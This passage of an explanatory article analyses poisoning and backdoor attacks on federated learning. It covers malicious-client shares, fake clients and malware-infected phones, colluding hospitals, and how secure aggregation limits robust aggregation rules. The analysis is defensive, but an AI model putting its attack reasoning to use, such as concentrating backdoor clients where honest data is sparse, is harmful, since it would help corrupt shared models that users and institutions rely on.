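A rough calculation shows why the share of malicious clients matters. Suppose all updates have length L, and each honest one has a component of 0.1L along a shared direction, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.01 between honest updates. If 20 percent of clients are malicious and all push in the same other direction, they move the average by 0.2L, while the honest clients move it by 0.08L along theirs. If only 0.1 percent are malicious, their contribution falls to 0.001L on average, about a hundredth of the honest one. The bounded-harm claim then holds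 quite well, even if the server can't identify the malicious clients.

### Limits of the production estimate

Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, and their result for the plain mean depends on this choice. A single very long update can ruin an unprotected model. In the FEMNIST test, the server drew 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01 percent of clients were malicious, it would draw one only two or three times, and on average the first would come at about round 200. The reported accuracy may therefore date from before the damage. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since the paper gives 10 points in its introduction and about 2 in its results.

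A production server can draw up to 5,000 clients per round, and at that size, with the same malicious share, about two rounds in five would include a malicious client. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds make this attack worse for the plain mean. Limiting the length of each update removes this effect, because the malicious clients' influence then depends on their share of the round.

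Khan and colleagues later tested the plain mean on posts by some 342,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round. An attack that did serious damage when 20 percent of clients were malicious had no effect below 2 percent. But at 2 percent, nearly two-thirds of rounds would include at least one malicious client. If those clients had sent extremely long vectors, they would almost certainly have corrupted the plain mean. The attack must therefore have been milder, or the server's optimiser, Adam, must have dampened it by rescaling each step according to the size of recent ones.

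Shejwalkar and colleagues also left out backdoors. The share of malicious clients in the whole federation can be misleading for these attacks because, under the breakdown condition, malicious clients need to outnumber only the honest clients whose data affects the same parameters. In a federation of a billion phones, 0.01 percent is 100,000 devices, more than the number of people who write in many minority languages. A limit on update length still weakens such an attack, but few honest updates would correct it.

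### Fake clients and infected devices

The production estimate assumes that the operator keeps out fake accounts. Mouri and colleagues describe two attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, in which the attacker runs simulated clients instead of breaking into phones. This makes a 20 percent share fairly easy to reach, but a server that verifies clients may detect the simulated ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an operator with millions of fake accounts should fix its verification before it deploys federated learning. If so, much of the protection comes from checking devices, and the aggregation rule has to handle only the few attackers who get through.

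Mouri and colleagues consider malware a more realistic route. In their hypothetical attack on Google's keyboard app, Gboard, malicious apps or compromised software updates infect many phones, each of which then runs the uncoordinated attack described earlier. They point out that malware such as Triada and Joker has already spread on Android, though not to attack federated learning. The attacker avoids the effort of coordinating the phones and the risk that network traffic exposes them, but still has to infect a large number of phones.

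Cheap sensors and household devices may be easier targets. Dang and colleagues list weak hardware protection, infrequent security updates and physical access among the risks of these devices. Al-Masri adds that faulty sensors and transmission errors can corrupt updates without any attacker. A malicious or faulty share of 10 or 20 percent of devices is more plausible in a small network of this kind than among a billion phones.

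### Hospitals and banks

In a federation of ten hospitals, a single malicious hospital is 10 percent of the members, far more than 0.1 percent, and it takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues still think such attacks are unlikely, because the members have contracts with one another and professional staff maintain their software. An attacker would have to break into a hospital's systems and stay there throughout training, or the hospital itself would have to carry out the attack and risk prosecution.

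Individual patients or customers could still supply false data. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions that each collect data from many people, and either spread the malicious people evenly or concentrated them in a few institutions. Neither arrangement affected accuracy, even with the plain mean, because honest data far outweighed the false.

Institutions may also have their own reasons to cheat. In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) consider hospitals that train together without a central server and check one another's updates. One hospital might copy another's update to obtain the shared model without doing any work, or vote to reject a rival's valid updates. If the defence penalises unusual updates, the hospital could justify such a vote by calling the rival's updates unusual.

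Mistakes also do more harm in a small federation. If a server rejects one honest phone out of a million, other phones probably hold similar data. But the model permanently loses data on a rare disease if the server expels the only hospital that treats it. Abed and colleagues therefore reserve permanent exclusion for conduct that no honest member could produce, such as resubmitting an exact copy of an earlier update. A statistical anomaly leads only to a temporary suspension. On a set of tissue images, their method identified malicious updates with 49 percent higher precision than the best earlier framework when the data was uneven, and 206 percent higher precision on random samples.

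### Secure aggregation

A production server may not have access to individual updates. Under secure aggregation, the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues described at the start, it can compute only their sum. If three clients hold the values 1, 1 and 50, the server gets a total of 52. The values 17, 17 and 18 give the same total, so the total does not show whether there is an outlier. Phones often lose their connection during a round, which would leave some masks uncancelled, so clients also exchange encrypted pieces of their secrets that let the remaining clients remove those masks.

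Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. The plain mean needs nothing more, so it works unchanged, but Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust need information about individual updates. The server can ask clients to scale down their own updates, but a malicious client will ignore the request.

Additional cryptography can restore some checks. A client can attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is shorter than the limit, which reveals nothing else about the update. Several servers can jointly compute distances on encrypted pieces of the updates, so that no server sees a whole update. Updates can also be aggregated inside protected hardware that the server's operator cannot inspect. Dang and colleagues note that this kind of cryptographic protection can add communication and computation, which matters most for weak devices. A length limit needs one proof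 per client, whereas Krum needs a comparison for every pair of updates.

The server can also divide the clients into groups, run secure aggregation within each group and apply a robust rule to the group averages. This is bucketing with hidden members, so one malicious client again contaminates its whole group. With groups of 100, about 1 percent of groups are contaminated if 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, and about 10 percent if 0.1 percent are. A median over the group averages can tolerate both. If 20 percent of clients are malicious, practically every group of 100 is contaminated, as are 89 percent of groups of ten. Whether privacy and robust aggregation are compatible therefore depends largely on the same estimate of how many clients are malicious.

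### What operators have published

Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule federated learning applications used in practice. They cited documents that Google, IBM, Apple and the Chinese bank WeBank published between 2017 and 2021. Because this evidence covers only designs published by then, it does not establish which rules these companies use now, or what checks they run on devices and accounts before averaging.

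The production estimate has not been tested on production data either. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real federated datasets are proprietary, so they used public ones and simulated production conditions with many clients and unevenly distributed data.

Attacks on deployed systems could also be hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a small loss of accuracy may go undetected because the operator doesn't know how accurate the model would have been without the attack. With secure aggregation, the server also can't examine individual updates afterwards. A lack of reported attacks would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened.
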